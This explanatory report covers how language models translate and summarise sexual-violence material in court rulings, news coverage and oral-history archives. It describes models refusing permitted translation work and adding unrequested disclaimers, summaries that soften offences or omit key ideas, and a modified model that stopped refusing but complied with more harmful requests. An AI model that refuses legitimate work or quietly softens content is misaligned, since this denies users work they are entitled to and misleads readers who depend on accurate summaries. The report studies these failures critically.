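An organization that runs its own model can place a standing instruction, called the system prompt, before every request. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried several on Llama, using 250 requests that had previously drawn a refusal or disclaimer and 250 that had not. The sentence "You are an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court", followed by the court's French and German names, reduced refusals the most. It halved the refusal rate and also reduced disclaimers. Writing the prompt in the language of the request reduced refusals further.

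A much longer version of the prompt described the court's work, warned that documents might contain explicit or violent material, and told the model to reproduce everything without refusing, softening or commenting. It mainly suppressed disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals, which is odd because it permitted what the model was refusing to do. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that mentioning explicit and violent material adds to the words that a model has learned to associate with refusal. They ran each prompt only once per request and call for a larger analysis before anyone relies on the details.

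The *COVER* results also suggest that a model without a system prompt can be unusually cautious. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused almost 60% of the hadith translations without a system prompt but refused nothing with one, even when the prompt stressed ethics. The ethical prompt made other models refuse more. Llama 3 8B refused no requests for keywords without a system prompt and all of them with the ethical one, and GPT-4o-mini refused 78% of the hadith translations with the ethical prompt. Vague appeals to ethics therefore have unpredictable effects. Describing the documents may not help much either, since telling Llama 3 8B that its texts were historical and religious hardly changed how often it refused. The court's sentence may have worked better because it describes the user, or just because Llama 3.3 is a larger and newer model.

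Wuhrmann and colleagues also modified Llama so that it stopped refusing altogether, but it then complied with 55.5% of the harmful requests in a standard safety test, up from 14.5%. Most organizations would find it simpler and safer to choose a model that doesn't refuse this material in the first place.

### The hardest passages only

Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against reading their rates as failure rates in daily use. They searched 15,000 rulings for the 100 worst passages, so a clerk who translates a typical page will see far fewer refusals.

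The choice of extracts also affects how to interpret the refusals. Of the 100 extracts, 89 fall into a category that combines sexual content with offences against minors, and many of them concern children. Developers intend their models to be strict about such content. OpenAI's rule on transforming user-supplied text does not exempt sexual content involving minors from its restrictions, so some refusals by its GPT-OSS model may have been correct under its policy. Wuhrmann and colleagues accept that refusals and disclaimers are expected for such content outside criminal law. A court with a lawful reason to translate these passages still has a problem, but the reported rates probably overstate it for rulings on the rape of an adult. Nobody has published separate figures for those rulings.

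All five models are open and fairly small, because the court needs models that fit on its own hardware. The results can't show how the large commercial models behave. Small models can still do the task, since Qwen3 32B completed the whole set without a refusal or disclaimer. The researchers describe refusal on this set as "largely solved" and plan a harder one. That is fair for three of the five models, which refused at most 0.2% of requests, but not yet for Llama, which the court was using in 2026.

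### Whether warnings help readers

Gemma's disclaimers might still be worth having if they protected readers from distress. Psychologists have tested this with trigger warnings, which tell people that upsetting material is coming. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results of all the experiments they could find, 12 studies according to PsyPost's *Trigger warnings do not work according to recent meta-analysis*. Warnings reliably made people more anxious beforehand, but they did not change how people felt about the material once they saw it, and they did not improve learning. They either had no effect on whether people avoided the material or, in some circumstances, made people more likely to look at it.

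One of the earlier experiments used material similar to the court's. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes how Kimble, Koide and Flack gave 123 students a positive, negative or neutral warning before a passage that involved physical and sexual assault. The students' distress was highest right after reading and lower two days later, whichever warning they had received. Every group got a warning, so the experiment can't show what happens without one. But the same article cites six studies by Sanson and colleagues in which people who got no warning reacted much like those who did.

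People in a laboratory may feel obliged to keep reading, so Bridgland and two other colleagues followed 261 people aged 17 to 25 through a week of ordinary social media use. Almost 90% of those who saw a warning looked at the content anyway, as The Independent's *New research exposes the problem with trigger warnings* reports, and people with a history of trauma were no more likely to avoid it. The most common reason people gave for looking was curiosity, according to PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*.

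None of these experiments involved court clerks or comments from a language model. If anything, a clerk has less to gain from a warning than the participants did. She pasted in the passage herself and has to read it, so a warning can't prepare her or give her a choice. A notice at the end of a translation also comes too late to prepare any reader.

Gemma's disclaimers would also be unreliable warnings for readers who want them. All 100 passages are severe, yet Gemma added comments to only about a quarter of its translations, and the same request can produce a comment one day and none the next. A reader who relied on the comments would wrongly assume that a passage without one was mild. A court that wants to warn its staff can reliably do so by labeling the case files, which doesn't require a language model.

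### Softened translations

Softened wording is harder to notice than a refusal or a comment. Swiss law, for example, punishes "sexuelle Nötigung" (sexual coercion) much more severely than "sexuelle Belästigung" (sexual harassment). A translator who writes "sexual harassment" for both makes a serious crime look like a minor offence, and someone reading only the English can't tell.

Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to measure softening. They asked the same three judges whether each answer had deliberately dropped or toned down explicit details, beyond the shortening the task required. The judges did not agree reliably, with a kappa of 0.40 for summaries and 0.05 for translations, and the researchers left softening out of their main results.

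The judges hardly ever reported softening, so they agreed on nearly every translation. But with a label this rare, the kappa of 0.05 means that when one judge reported softening, another reported it for the same translation only about one time in 20. Perhaps the models rarely softened their translations and the few reports were noise, or perhaps they did soften some and the judges couldn't recognize it. The cut after 1,500 characters probably made softening harder to spot, since a judge who sees half of a translation can't tell whether the other half is complete.

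Some evidence favors the first reading. The judges also rated translation quality from 1 to 5, with instructions to treat any softening or omission as an error, and Llama's translations averaged between 4.1 and 4.6 depending on the judge. Translations that routinely left out the assault would be unlikely to score so well. But an average like that could still hide a wrong word in one sentence, and one word may decide which offence the reader thinks a man committed. The evidence on paraphrasing is less reassuring, because GPT-4o-mini made taboo sentences much milder when Ferrara and colleagues asked it only to rephrase them. A translator has less freedom than someone who paraphrases, but still has to choose among several words for most acts.

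The results for summaries are more worrying. One judge reported softening in 12.3% of Llama's summaries, but in only 3.7% of those by the version the researchers had modified to stop refusing. These numbers alone are weak evidence, because summaries leave things out by design and the two versions wrote summaries of different lengths. But the researchers also read some of the summaries and found that the original Llama sometimes left out crucial details of the offence that the modified version kept. If that is typical, the training that makes a model refuse some requests also makes it less exact when it answers some others.

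The question put to the judges may have been too vague. To answer it, a judge has to guess what a normal summary would have omitted and whether the model left something out on purpose. Narrower questions, such as whether the output names the same offence, says that the victim refused, and mentions the force that the court found, would probably get more consistent answers. Clerks at the Swiss court can answer these for a translation because they have the original and can read it, but a colleague who sees only the summary can't.

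## Newsroom codes on sexual violence and the effect of wording on readers

Journalists have long condensed accounts of abuse for readers who can't check the result. A journalist covering a trial may turn a week of testimony into 600 words, and few readers will see a transcript. Press regulators, professional associations and support organizations have written rules for this work. Many of these rules are based on the assumption that wording changes whom readers blame, which psychologists and linguists have studied.

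These codes differ in how binding they are. UK newspapers and magazines that join the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) accept the Editors' Code by contract, according to *The Editors' Codebook* (2026) from the Editors' Code of Practice Committee. IPSO can order a correction and, in extreme cases, impose a fine. The US Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) has a voluntary code, which its members voted to revise in October 2026 for the first time in 12 years, with 93% in favor, according to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The Dart Center advised journalists who cover trauma until Columbia University closed it in 2025, and the Global Center for Journalism and Trauma continues its work. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, lets reporters apply its handbook as they see fit. RAINN,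 an American organization that supports victims of sexual violence, also publishes a media guide.

IPSO's code is the only one of these with penalties, but the regulator's guidance for editors, *Sexual offences*, explains that the code does not set the language journalists must use. The guidance asks them to avoid terms that sensationalize the offence, apportion blame or imply that the victim consented. The previous SPJ code (2014) asked for "heightened sensitivity" toward victims of sex crimes but did not explain what that meant for word choice. Telling a summarizer to "follow journalistic standards" therefore gives it very little guidance on wording. The detailed advice comes from trainers and support organizations, who can't enforce it.

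### What the codes and guides ask for

The codes agree most on naming the act correctly. Dart Center Europe's *The Dart Center Guide to Reporting on Sexual Violence* (2011) tells journalists that rape is not "sex" and that a pattern of abuse is not an "affair". The CDC, the US public health agency, rejects "sex scandal" because the phrase removes the distinction between a consensual act and a potential crime. The concern is accuracy as much as respect, because "had sex with" normally describes something two people agreed to and is therefore false in a report of a rape. UNESCO's *Reporting on Violence against Women and Girls* (2019) replaces "crime of passion" with "domestic murder" because the older phrase presents the killer's feelings as an explanation.

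Allegations are harder to word, because the writer has to avoid casting doubt on them or treating them as proven. UNESCO objects to "she confesses to having been raped" because "confesses" suggests that she did something wrong, and recommends "says she has been raped" instead. RAINN (2025) prefers "reported" to "claimed" for a similar reason. The Editors' Code also protects the accused by requiring the press to distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact.

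IPSO adds that if a newspaper reports the opening of a trial, it should also report the outcome, particularly an acquittal. *Victims of sexual assault*, from the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, includes a case that shows why. A Brighton newspaper covered the trial of a woman who was charged with assault and with wasting police time by saying that someone had sexually assaulted her. The court later acquitted her. A model could summarize the newspaper's article accurately and still leave readers thinking that she had probably lied. It can't report an acquittal that the article doesn't mention, but it can give the article's date and say that the trial was still in progress.

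RAINN advises leaving out the victim's drinking unless it is relevant. Readers usually assume a writer had a reason to include a detail, so "she had been drinking" suggests that the drinking helps explain the assault. The same reasoning applies to her clothes and sexual history. The Editors' Code has a similar relevance test for other personal details, including illness, religion and sexual orientation.

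The advice on graphic detail is sensible but vague. Dart Center Europe warns that too much can be gratuitous and too little can weaken the survivor's case. The International Federation of Journalists (IFJ) gives nearly the same warning. UNESCO explains the second risk more fully, saying that a reader who learns too little may underestimate how serious the violence was. A writer who wants a more definite test can ask what a reader would get wrong without the detail. Without the pharmacist's "no", a reader might think she had welcomed the manager's hand on her waist, whereas a fuller description of how he held her would change the reader's understanding much less.

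Headlines need particular care because many people read nothing else. UNESCO points out that social media users sometimes share links without opening them, and it tells journalists to check headlines for stereotypes, voyeurism and disrespect to the victim. In *Reporting on Sexual Violence* (2021), Welsh Women's Aid asks journalists to keep graphic detail out of headlines. Under the Editors' Code, a headline that the article does not support breaches the accuracy clause. In an AI product, a notification, an email subject line or a chatbot's title for a conversation may serve as the headline. A careful summary of the pharmacist's complaint would still mislead the three managers if it arrived under the subject line "Shift dispute at Quay Street".

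### Where they disagree

The best-known disagreement is over "victim" and "survivor". Dart Center Europe warns that people may not wish to be called victims unless they choose the word themselves. A table in UNESCO's handbook recommends "survivor" and advises against "victim", because "survivor" emphasizes a person's ability to respond to adversity. But the same table recommends "reported victim", and the handbook uses "victim" throughout. IPSO explains that the Editors' Code uses "victims" because legal proceedings do, and suggests asking each interviewee whether she prefers "victim", "survivor" or neither.

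A summarizer usually has no way to find out whether a person prefers "victim" or "survivor." If the source text quotes a woman who calls herself a survivor, the summary can use her word. Otherwise, a role such as "the pharmacist" or "the witness" avoids the choice. Both words also imply that the alleged abuse happened, which is a problem before a finding of fact.

The codes also disagree about "alleged victim". UNESCO rejects the term because it seems to question the woman's word, while IPSO uses it in its guidance. UNESCO's alternative, "reported victim", is kinder but less clear, since a reader may wonder who did the reporting. Both phrases also attach the uncertainty to the woman instead of to what the man did. Opening with "She says that", as the good summary of the pharmacist's complaint does, avoids this problem.

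Guidance on the passive voice differs. *Words Matter* (2025), communications guidance on Gloucester City Council's website, tells writers to use "a man raped a woman" instead of "a woman was raped by a man", so that the sentence focuses on what the perpetrator did. UNESCO, however, recommends "She was raped" as the alternative to "She got herself raped". That sentence is passive and omits the perpetrator. UNESCO was correcting a different fault, but a model that learned phrases from its table would learn to make the same omission.

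The active sentence is safe in a press release about an unknown attacker. If it names a suspect, it presents him as guilty before his trial and could be libelous, so a writer who avoids the passive also needs to attribute the claim, as in "The woman told police that he raped her."

Newsrooms and courts also differ over helplines. Welsh Women's Aid calls it "vital" to direct readers to support, and UNESCO recommends listing shelters and legal aid. This makes sense for a newspaper, which has thousands of readers and can't know which of them are in danger, but not for a clerk who asks for a summary of a ruling. News articles about abuse often end with a helpline number, and models may have learned from them to add some of the notices that users don't request. A user who wants an article for publication may need the number, and can ask for it.

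### What the studies measured

The advice on wording assumes that word choice affects readers. The evidence supports this, but the studies measured different things, and some did not involve readers.

Janet Bavelas and Linda Coates examined the vocabulary of Canadian trial judgments on sexual assault in *Is It Sex or Assault?* (2001). The judges described the acts in erotic or affectionate terms more often than in terms of violence. Because the study examined only the judgments, it can't show how the wording affected readers. It is still a useful warning for summarizers, because an official document that establishes a crime may describe it in romantic language, and a model that copies the source's wording will repeat that language.

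In *Writing about Rape* (2001), Gerd Bohner had participants watch a film scene that depicted a rape and then describe it in their own words. They used the passive voice more for the rape than for other actions in the scene. Those who considered the victim more responsible, or who accepted more rape myths (false beliefs that excuse sexual violence or blame its victims), used it more. The passive may therefore reflect a writer's existing views. A model can write this way without holding those views because it learned from text by people who did.

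For *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence* (1995), Nancy Henley, Michelle Miller and Jo Anne Beazley tested readers with mock news reports of violent crimes, written in active and passive versions. Men who read about sexual violence in the passive thought the victim had suffered less harm and the perpetrator was less responsible. Women's judgements of harm and responsibility did not change in this way, but both sexes became more accepting of violence against women after reading the passive versions. An effect that appears in only one sex may be real, but it is also a common kind of false positive, so it shouldn't be the only support for a rule.

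A later experiment makes the general idea more credible. In *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible* (2016), Laura Niemi and Liane Young rewrote descriptions so that the sentences focused on the perpetrator instead of the victim, and readers then blamed the victim less. The experiment varied the focus of the sentences and not only the grammatical voice, so it was not a direct replication. Niemi and Young also found that people's moral values predicted how much they blamed victims, so careful wording will not make all readers agree.

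Wording may influence readers even when they have the original. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010), Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky described accidents either as caused by a person or as events that just happened, roughly the difference between "he tore the costume" and "the costume tore". Readers assigned more blame and wanted higher payments when the description presented a person as the cause, even when they could watch a video of the event. The events were accidents, and nobody disputed who was involved, but the result suggests that a clerk who has both the ruling and a badly worded summary could be influenced by the summary.

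The largest set of ratings comes from Italian news about femicide, the killing of women because they are women. Gosse Minnema and colleagues (2022), in *Dead or Murdered?*, asked people to rate how newspaper sentences presented responsibility, and trained language models to predict the ratings. The models predicted ratings of focus more accurately than ratings of blame, and ratings for perpetrators more accurately than ratings for victims. A program that checks summaries can therefore probably detect that the perpetrator has been left out more reliably than it can detect a hint that the woman provoked him.

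*Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (2023) builds on those ratings, which came from 240 participants and covered 400 sentences. To make the ratings comparable, the researchers used z-scores:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is a rating, m is the mean and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. A score of 0 is average, and −1 is one standard deviation below average. The researchers averaged the scores for each sentence, then used the best model from the earlier study to estimate scores for another 7,754 sentences.

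The sentences came from a collection of 2,734 articles on 582 femicides and 198 other cases of gender-based violence between 2012 and 2017. The researchers looked for pairs of sentences about the same case, one scoring below average for the perpetrator's perceived blame and the other above average. After manual filtering, they had 2,571 pairs, or 304 if each sentence could appear only once. Because both sentences in a pair describe the same case, a difference in score can't simply reflect one man having done something worse than another.

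Two things weaken the comparison. Most of the 8,154 scores are a model's predictions of how people would rate the sentences. The researchers also required the sentences in a pair to describe substantially overlapping events, but one may still contain facts that the other lacks, such as earlier violence by the husband.

The second weakness also matters because the researchers used the pairs to develop models that rewrite a sentence so that readers see the perpetrator as more responsible. A model trained on such pairs could learn to add incriminating facts instead of changing the grammar. That would be an error in a newspaper, and in a summary for a court it could damage a defendant's case.

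None of these experiments tested whole summaries of long documents. They make it likely that wording shifts blame, but they don't show how much one badly worded sentence would affect a manager reading a page about a complaint.

### One sentence rewritten four ways

Suppose that a tribunal has accepted the pharmacist's account, so that a summary can state it as fact.

> The manager held the pharmacist by the waist after she told him to let go.

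The manager is the subject, the verb describes what he did, and her refusal comes before his decision to continue. Each version below shifts responsibility differently.

> The pharmacist was held by the waist after she asked to be let go.

The reader still learns that someone used force and that she refused, but can't tell who did it. In a document that mentions a manager, a van driver and several colleagues, the reader might guess wrong. Adding "by the manager" restores the missing fact, though the sentence would still be passive. Leaving out who did it is therefore a more serious fault than using the passive voice.

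> There was physical contact between the manager and the pharmacist.

The noun "contact" can be used without naming who acted, and "between" presents the two people as equal participants. The wording also leaves out her refusal. A manager who reads this might reasonably ask what both of them were thinking.

> The manager embraced the pharmacist.

This version is the most misleading of the four, even though it names the man who acted and would pass a check for passive verbs. People embrace those they are fond of, so a reader will assume that she didn't mind unless the text indicates otherwise. Bavelas and Coates found this kind of vocabulary in the judgments.

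> The pharmacist was unable to make her manager let go.

This sentence presents what he did as something she failed to prevent, even though it is accurate and implies that she resisted. Readers are likely to ask why she couldn't free herself, when the more important question is why he didn't let go. An instruction to portray the victim as someone who acts could easily produce a sentence like this. The instruction works better when the summary reports what she did, such as saying "no" and telling him to take his hand away.

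### What a model can borrow

Most of the advice on language suits a summarizer because it follows from the need to be accurate. A model can name the offence that the source text establishes, say who committed it, attribute disputed claims and keep the title to what the summary supports. These rules apply to a newspaper, a personnel department or a court.

The advice on how much detail to leave out transfers less easily to AI summaries because it concerns publication. Newspapers limit detail partly to protect the public. UNESCO warns of copycat crimes and mentions an attack on a singer in Cambodia in December 1999 that was followed by six similar attacks the same month, though the sequence doesn't prove that the coverage caused them. A lawyer's private summary of a ruling carries no such risk, and the lawyer may need the length of the assault, the order of events and the exact threats to argue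 about sentencing.

Relevance also depends on the reader. A victim's drinking is usually irrelevant to a news report. In a trial about whether a woman was too drunk to consent, it may be the central fact, and a summary that omits it would be useless to the judge. It is therefore better to tell the model what the reader has to decide than to give it a rule such as "never mention alcohol," which would fail when alcohol matters most.

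UNESCO asks journalists to explain the background to an assault, including whether the victim had complained before and whether the authorities failed her. A summarizer should keep such facts when they are in the source text, even though they are easy to cut as background. It should not add statistics or earlier incidents from elsewhere, because readers would assume they came from the document.

A summary can also misrepresent a person by what it leaves out, even when every sentence is accurate. UNESCO cites interviews that the sociologist Johanna Foster and the lawyer Sherizaan Minwalla conducted with Yazidi women whom members of the Islamic State had raped in Iraq. The women wished the international press had focused less on the rapes and more on their people's history. A model summarizing an hour-long interview could easily make the same mistake, because the violence is the most striking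 part. The proportions of the original are a reasonable guide. If a woman spends most of the hour on her escape and her work since then, most of the summary should cover those subjects, unless the reader asked only about the crime.

Dart Center Europe suggests that reporters let survivors read parts of an article before publication, which can reveal factual errors. A model can't arrange this, but the journalist using it can. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the SPJ's committee proposed a rule that journalists are responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used". The draft avoided the term "AI" so that it would not date quickly. Under such a rule, a reporter who publishes a model's summary of a rape trial can't blame the model for the phrase "had sex". The rule would not cover a caseworker or a clerk, who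 is not a journalist and may never have read a guide to this kind of language.

### Loaded words in the source text

One objection to this advice is that a summarizer should not improve the source text. If a judge wrote "made love to" about a rape, a summarizer that substitutes a better phrase is editing the record.

The objection is right for translations. Suppose a judgment convicts a man of raping a woman but describes the act in those words. A lawyer who wants to show that the judge took the crime too lightly needs the phrase as evidence, and a translation that replaced it with "raped" would remove that evidence without anyone noticing. If a phrase is so odd that it may look like a mistranslation, a short note with the original words would help.

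A summarizer chooses its words even when it copies the judge's phrase. The verdict supports "The court convicted him of raping her." If the summary instead says "He made love to her", it asserts the judge's description in its own voice, without support from the verdict. When the judge's attitude matters to the reader, the summary can attribute the phrase: "The judge described the act as making love." This is faithful to both the verdict and the judge's wording, and lets the reader tell them apart.

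A summarizer can go too far in correcting a source's wording when the source doesn't settle what happened. Suppose an employer writes in a letter that a director "had an affair with" a trainee, and the trainee says in an attached statement that she agreed only because he threatened her job. A model that has learned not to call abuse an "affair" might write that he abused her, but nobody has yet established that. The summary should say that the employer calls it an affair and that the trainee says she agreed only because he threatened her job.

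If the letter is the only source, the model has no basis for replacing "affair" with a stronger word. It should also attribute the word neutrally. "What the employer calls an affair" hints that the employer is lying, much as "alleged victim" can hint that a woman is lying. "According to the employer, they had an affair" names the source without that hint.

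## AI summaries of interviews with Rape Crisis activists

Rape Crisis centres in England and Wales have supported survivors of sexual violence since the 1970s. Researchers at Oxford recently helped record an oral history of the movement. Rape Crisis England & Wales, the movement's national body, says the collection includes 140 hours of interviews with more than 35 founders, staff, volunteers and survivors. The public will be able to listen to the interviews at the British Library from 2027.

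The archive needs a 250-word summary for every 30 minutes of interview, so that listeners can navigate the recordings and search engines can connect them with other collections. That is about 70,000 words for 140 hours. Mulcahy and Whittingdale (2026), in *Can AI understand feminist discourse?*, report that good summaries took them an average of two days per interview. They consulted National Life Stories, which will catalogue the collection, and then asked the interviewees for permission to have AI write first drafts. They promised to check these drafts against the transcripts. ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, produced 17 summaries within Oxford's closed computing environment.

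The drafts kept to the word limit and were very good on facts such as a woman's birthplace, number of siblings, parents' occupations and past workplaces. They were much weaker on ideas. Each researcher independently began to doubt that the drafts captured what interviewees said about the objectification of women, the sexualization of girls, trauma, sisterhood, "radical listening", the dynamics of collectives and intersectionality. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine, so that a Black woman may face problems that neither explains alone.

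### One passage in two versions

Mulcahy and Whittingdale publish one example, with permission. In about 500 words of transcript, an interviewee discusses why Rape Crisis centres need specialist services for Women of Colour. According to ChatGPT's draft, she sees context as everything, and this way of thinking moves attention from identity alone to "the social crossroads where harm is produced". The researchers wrote that she describes in detail the system in which rape occurs, listing racism, misogyny, patriarchy, capitalism and the family, and that she describes intersectionality as a crossroads of social inequality.

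The researchers' main objection is that the draft leaves out the structural causes of sexual violence, and they are clearly right. Readers learn that violence has a context but not what the interviewee thinks that context is. The draft also uses "harm" where the researchers use "rape", a softening they don't comment on.

They also object that the draft describes causes that are everywhere as if they were in one place. This objection is less convincing because their own version also uses a crossroads. The image comes from Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who coined "intersectionality" in 1989 and compared it to traffic at an intersection. ChatGPT kept the image but left out the explanation of what meets there.

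Finally, the draft never uses the word "intersectionality", although "intersectionality" and "intersectional" appear 47 times in the interview, so a reader who searches the catalogue for the word would not find the passage. The researchers add that the draft treats the crossroads as unconnected with identity. That criticism seems a little harsh, since "identity alone" implies that identity still matters, and a reader who knows the theory might recognize it in the draft.

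Neither version mentions services for Women of Colour, which the passage was about, though other sentences in the full summaries may. If they don't, the researchers' version also fails a reader who wants to set up such a service.

### Why the concept went missing

Mulcahy and Whittingdale blame the training data. The internet contains a huge amount of pornographic and misogynistic material, and rape often goes undiscussed there, so they think a model trained on it reproduces the dominant view of sexual violence. Some bias of this kind is likely. But the training data also include decades of feminist scholarship, and ChatGPT can define intersectionality when asked, so its omission of that concept still needs explaining.

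Their explanation also fits the list of weak subjects poorly. Misogynistic websites might distort what a model writes about the objectification of women, but they have little to do with how a collective makes decisions. Most of the weak subjects are abstract, whereas a birthplace or a parent's job is a concrete fact that a speaker can state in one sentence.

Research on other subjects finds a similar weakness. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) compared how people and a model sorted material from research on human–robot interaction into themes. The two agreed less on abstract themes, and the model scattered what people had grouped as "power dynamics" across several categories. However, *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) found that GPT-4o's themes were more general and more focused on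 systems than those of human researchers, who were better at noticing emotions and personal experiences. So models don't always avoid structural explanations. They may just tend to produce general statements, such as "context is everything."

The word limit can't be the whole explanation. At a normal speaking pace, half an hour of interview is about 4,500 words, so a 250-word summary has room for about 28 words on a 500-word passage. The researchers used 29 words and ChatGPT used 23, so ChatGPT had room to include the word "intersectionality".

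A tight word limit does force a model to choose what to keep, though. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize scientific texts, and some of the models also summarize meeting transcripts, in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers then checked which questions about each text could still be answered from the summary. As the limit shrank, the models were consistent in which kinds of information they kept, but their choices matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly. A model's answers about what was important didn't reliably predict what it would keep, either. An archivist therefore can't reliably find out what ChatGPT will omit by asking it which ideas matter.

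The prompt may also have contributed. To avoid invented content, the researchers told ChatGPT to use only the transcript and not online sources. This was sensible, but it couldn't remove what the model learned in training, and it didn't mention that future readers will search for concepts. The researchers also describe summarizing sections of interviews. If ChatGPT received one section at a time, it may have seen only a few of the 47 mentions. Telling it to name the causes the speaker gives, in her own terms, might have fixed the draft.

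### Care records with the gender swapped

One published example can't separate these explanations. A study of social care shows how a controlled comparison can at least isolate one cause of omissions. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London local authority's records and made a second version of each, changing only the gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. A consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from how the model treated gender.

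Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems in the summaries about men. The average differences were modest, but some individual ones were serious. In one pair of summaries, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". Two older models, BART and T5, also showed some differences.

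Gemma also tended to write that "the text describes" a woman's care needs, while stating a man's directly. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in the women's summaries and 2,726 times in the men's. Such sentences give the topic of a record without its content. ChatGPT's draft similarly reported that the activist talked about context.

The differences came mainly from what the models left out. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented a diagnosis. The length limit didn't explain the gap in tone between men's and women's summaries, because the gap didn't change significantly across the six settings.

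Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* reports Google's reply that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available. Gender still affects newer models' judgements in a related task. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) had five models judge how urgently emergency patients needed care, and changed the patients' gender in the same way. All five changed more of their judgements than chance would explain. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the urgency of women's cases more than twice as often as men's. The errors of GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 were nearly balanced between the sexes, but changing the gender still altered about one in ten of GPT-4.1-Nano's judgements and one in eight of Mistral-Small-3.2's.

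*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later article, concludes from Rickman's results that the bias came from one model's training choices and is avoidable. That seems right, and it complicates Mulcahy and Whittingdale's explanation. Llama 3 and Gemma were both trained on vast amounts of online text, but only Gemma showed the gap, so bias in that text doesn't by itself determine what a model will omit. The article also says that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety, but Rickman found that Gemma mentioned mental health more for men and that BART used "emotional" more for women.

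### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers can't just swap the gender in an interview about rape. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence because changing the pronouns would have described a different situation. For the Oxford interviews, it would be better to compare passages matched by length and difficulty, such as one speaker explaining the structural causes of rape and another, perhaps a trade unionist, explaining the structural causes of low pay. If a model named racism and capitalism as causes of low pay but reduced them to "context" for rape, that would support the training-data explanation. If it left out or downplayed the causes in both, abstraction would be the more likely problem.

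The comparison should include several models, change the length limit and the prompt separately, and repeat each request. People who haven't seen the AI drafts must write the human summaries, since reading a draft can influence what they think belongs in a summary.

Raters shouldn't know who wrote which summary. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators chose between labels that people and a model had given to passages from software engineering research, without knowing which were which, and preferred the model's labels 61% of the time. This shows that experts don't always favor human work when they can't identify it, though not that Mulcahy and Whittingdale would have preferred ChatGPT's drafts. The evaluators liked how concise and specific the model's labels were, which can make human labels look less precise even when they contain more interpretation. So raters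 should also answer narrow questions, such as whether a summary includes the causes that the speaker gave.

### Consent and the speaker's own check

The activist had explained why she thinks rape happens, but with the draft about context, the catalogue would have recorded only that she thinks context matters. Although the draft contains no obvious factual error, it is unfaithful to what she said and fails to respect her dignity, because it treats her as a source of biographical facts and omits the argument she wanted people to hear. A summarizer can report her claim that capitalism contributes to rape without agreeing with it.

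The Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018) asks people who use interviews to remain true to the narrator's "words and meanings". They may reach conclusions she would reject, provided they cite evidence. Someone writing a catalogue entry has less freedom, because the entry is meant to tell listeners what is on the recording.

The association also strongly recommends that narrators review and approve the recording or transcript before its release. This would be easy to extend to summaries, since an average interview in the Oxford collection lasts about four hours and needs about 2,000 words of summary, which takes ten minutes to read. The speaker can judge better than anyone else whether "context" covers what she meant. Some speakers will be unreachable or won't want to revisit the subject, so researchers should offer the review rather than require it, and always check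 the summary themselves.

Mulcahy and Whittingdale were right to ask for separate consent to the use of AI. The Oral History Association's *OHA Core Principles* (2018) call for consent and participation to continue until the end products exist, and a summary is an end product. The interviewees had already received the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies' *Our policies*, which explain the permanent public record and the rules for redaction but don't mention AI. Consent to a public archive doesn't imply consent to processing by a commercial model. Before she consents to that, an interviewee needs to know which system will process her transcript, whether the company may train on it and who will check the result. She should also be able to refuse and still have her interview archived.

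One partial solution is a closed system like SpeakEZ, which Douglas Boyd, who directs an oral history center at the University of Kentucky, designed so that no interview content is used for machine learning. He explains why in the Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026).

The interviewee can't consent for other people she mentions, such as a survivor she once helped. The Oxford project may close parts of a recording for such a person's likely lifetime if listeners could identify her, including by piecing together separate details (jigsaw identification). ChatGPT's skill with family and work history is therefore a risk, because those details can help identify someone. A summary made from the full transcript could reveal something the archive has closed, so it is safest to redact the transcript before summarizing it.

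### Finding the interview in the catalogue

Omissions from a summary matter more in an audio archive than in most other places, because a researcher can't skim a four-hour recording the way a clerk can skim a written ruling. If the summary leaves out "intersectionality", a historian who searches for the term may never learn that one activist kept returning to it, unless the archive also makes the transcripts searchable.

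Checking a summary sentence by sentence misses omissions, so the checker should listen to the section and note its main points before opening the draft. This takes some of the time the AI saved. A program can help by listing the terms a speaker uses most and marking those missing from the summary. It would have caught a word mentioned 47 times, but it would miss an idea the speaker never named.

Chris Pandza, who worked on the Obama Presidency Oral History, is more optimistic about such tools. In *New article on using AI to organize and curate large collections*, Pandza argues that computational methods can deepen close engagement with testimony if users keep examining the methods' biases. For a catalogue, that should include marking which summaries began as AI drafts, so that historians know to check the recording when one of those summaries doesn't mention the concept they're looking for.

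## Search summaries that accuse the wrong person or expose a victim

Clerks, caseworkers and archivists can compare a model's summary with the document they started from, but people who use AI search start with only a question. The system looks for web pages, and a model writes one answer from passages on several of them. Google places these answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results and offers a conversational version called AI Mode. Microsoft's Copilot also searches the web. Readers haven't chosen the pages and often don't open them, and the person an answer describes may never learn that it exists. If an answer blames the wrong person for a crime or reveals a victim's identity, nobody is likely to correct it before others read it.

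### A court reporter described as the offender

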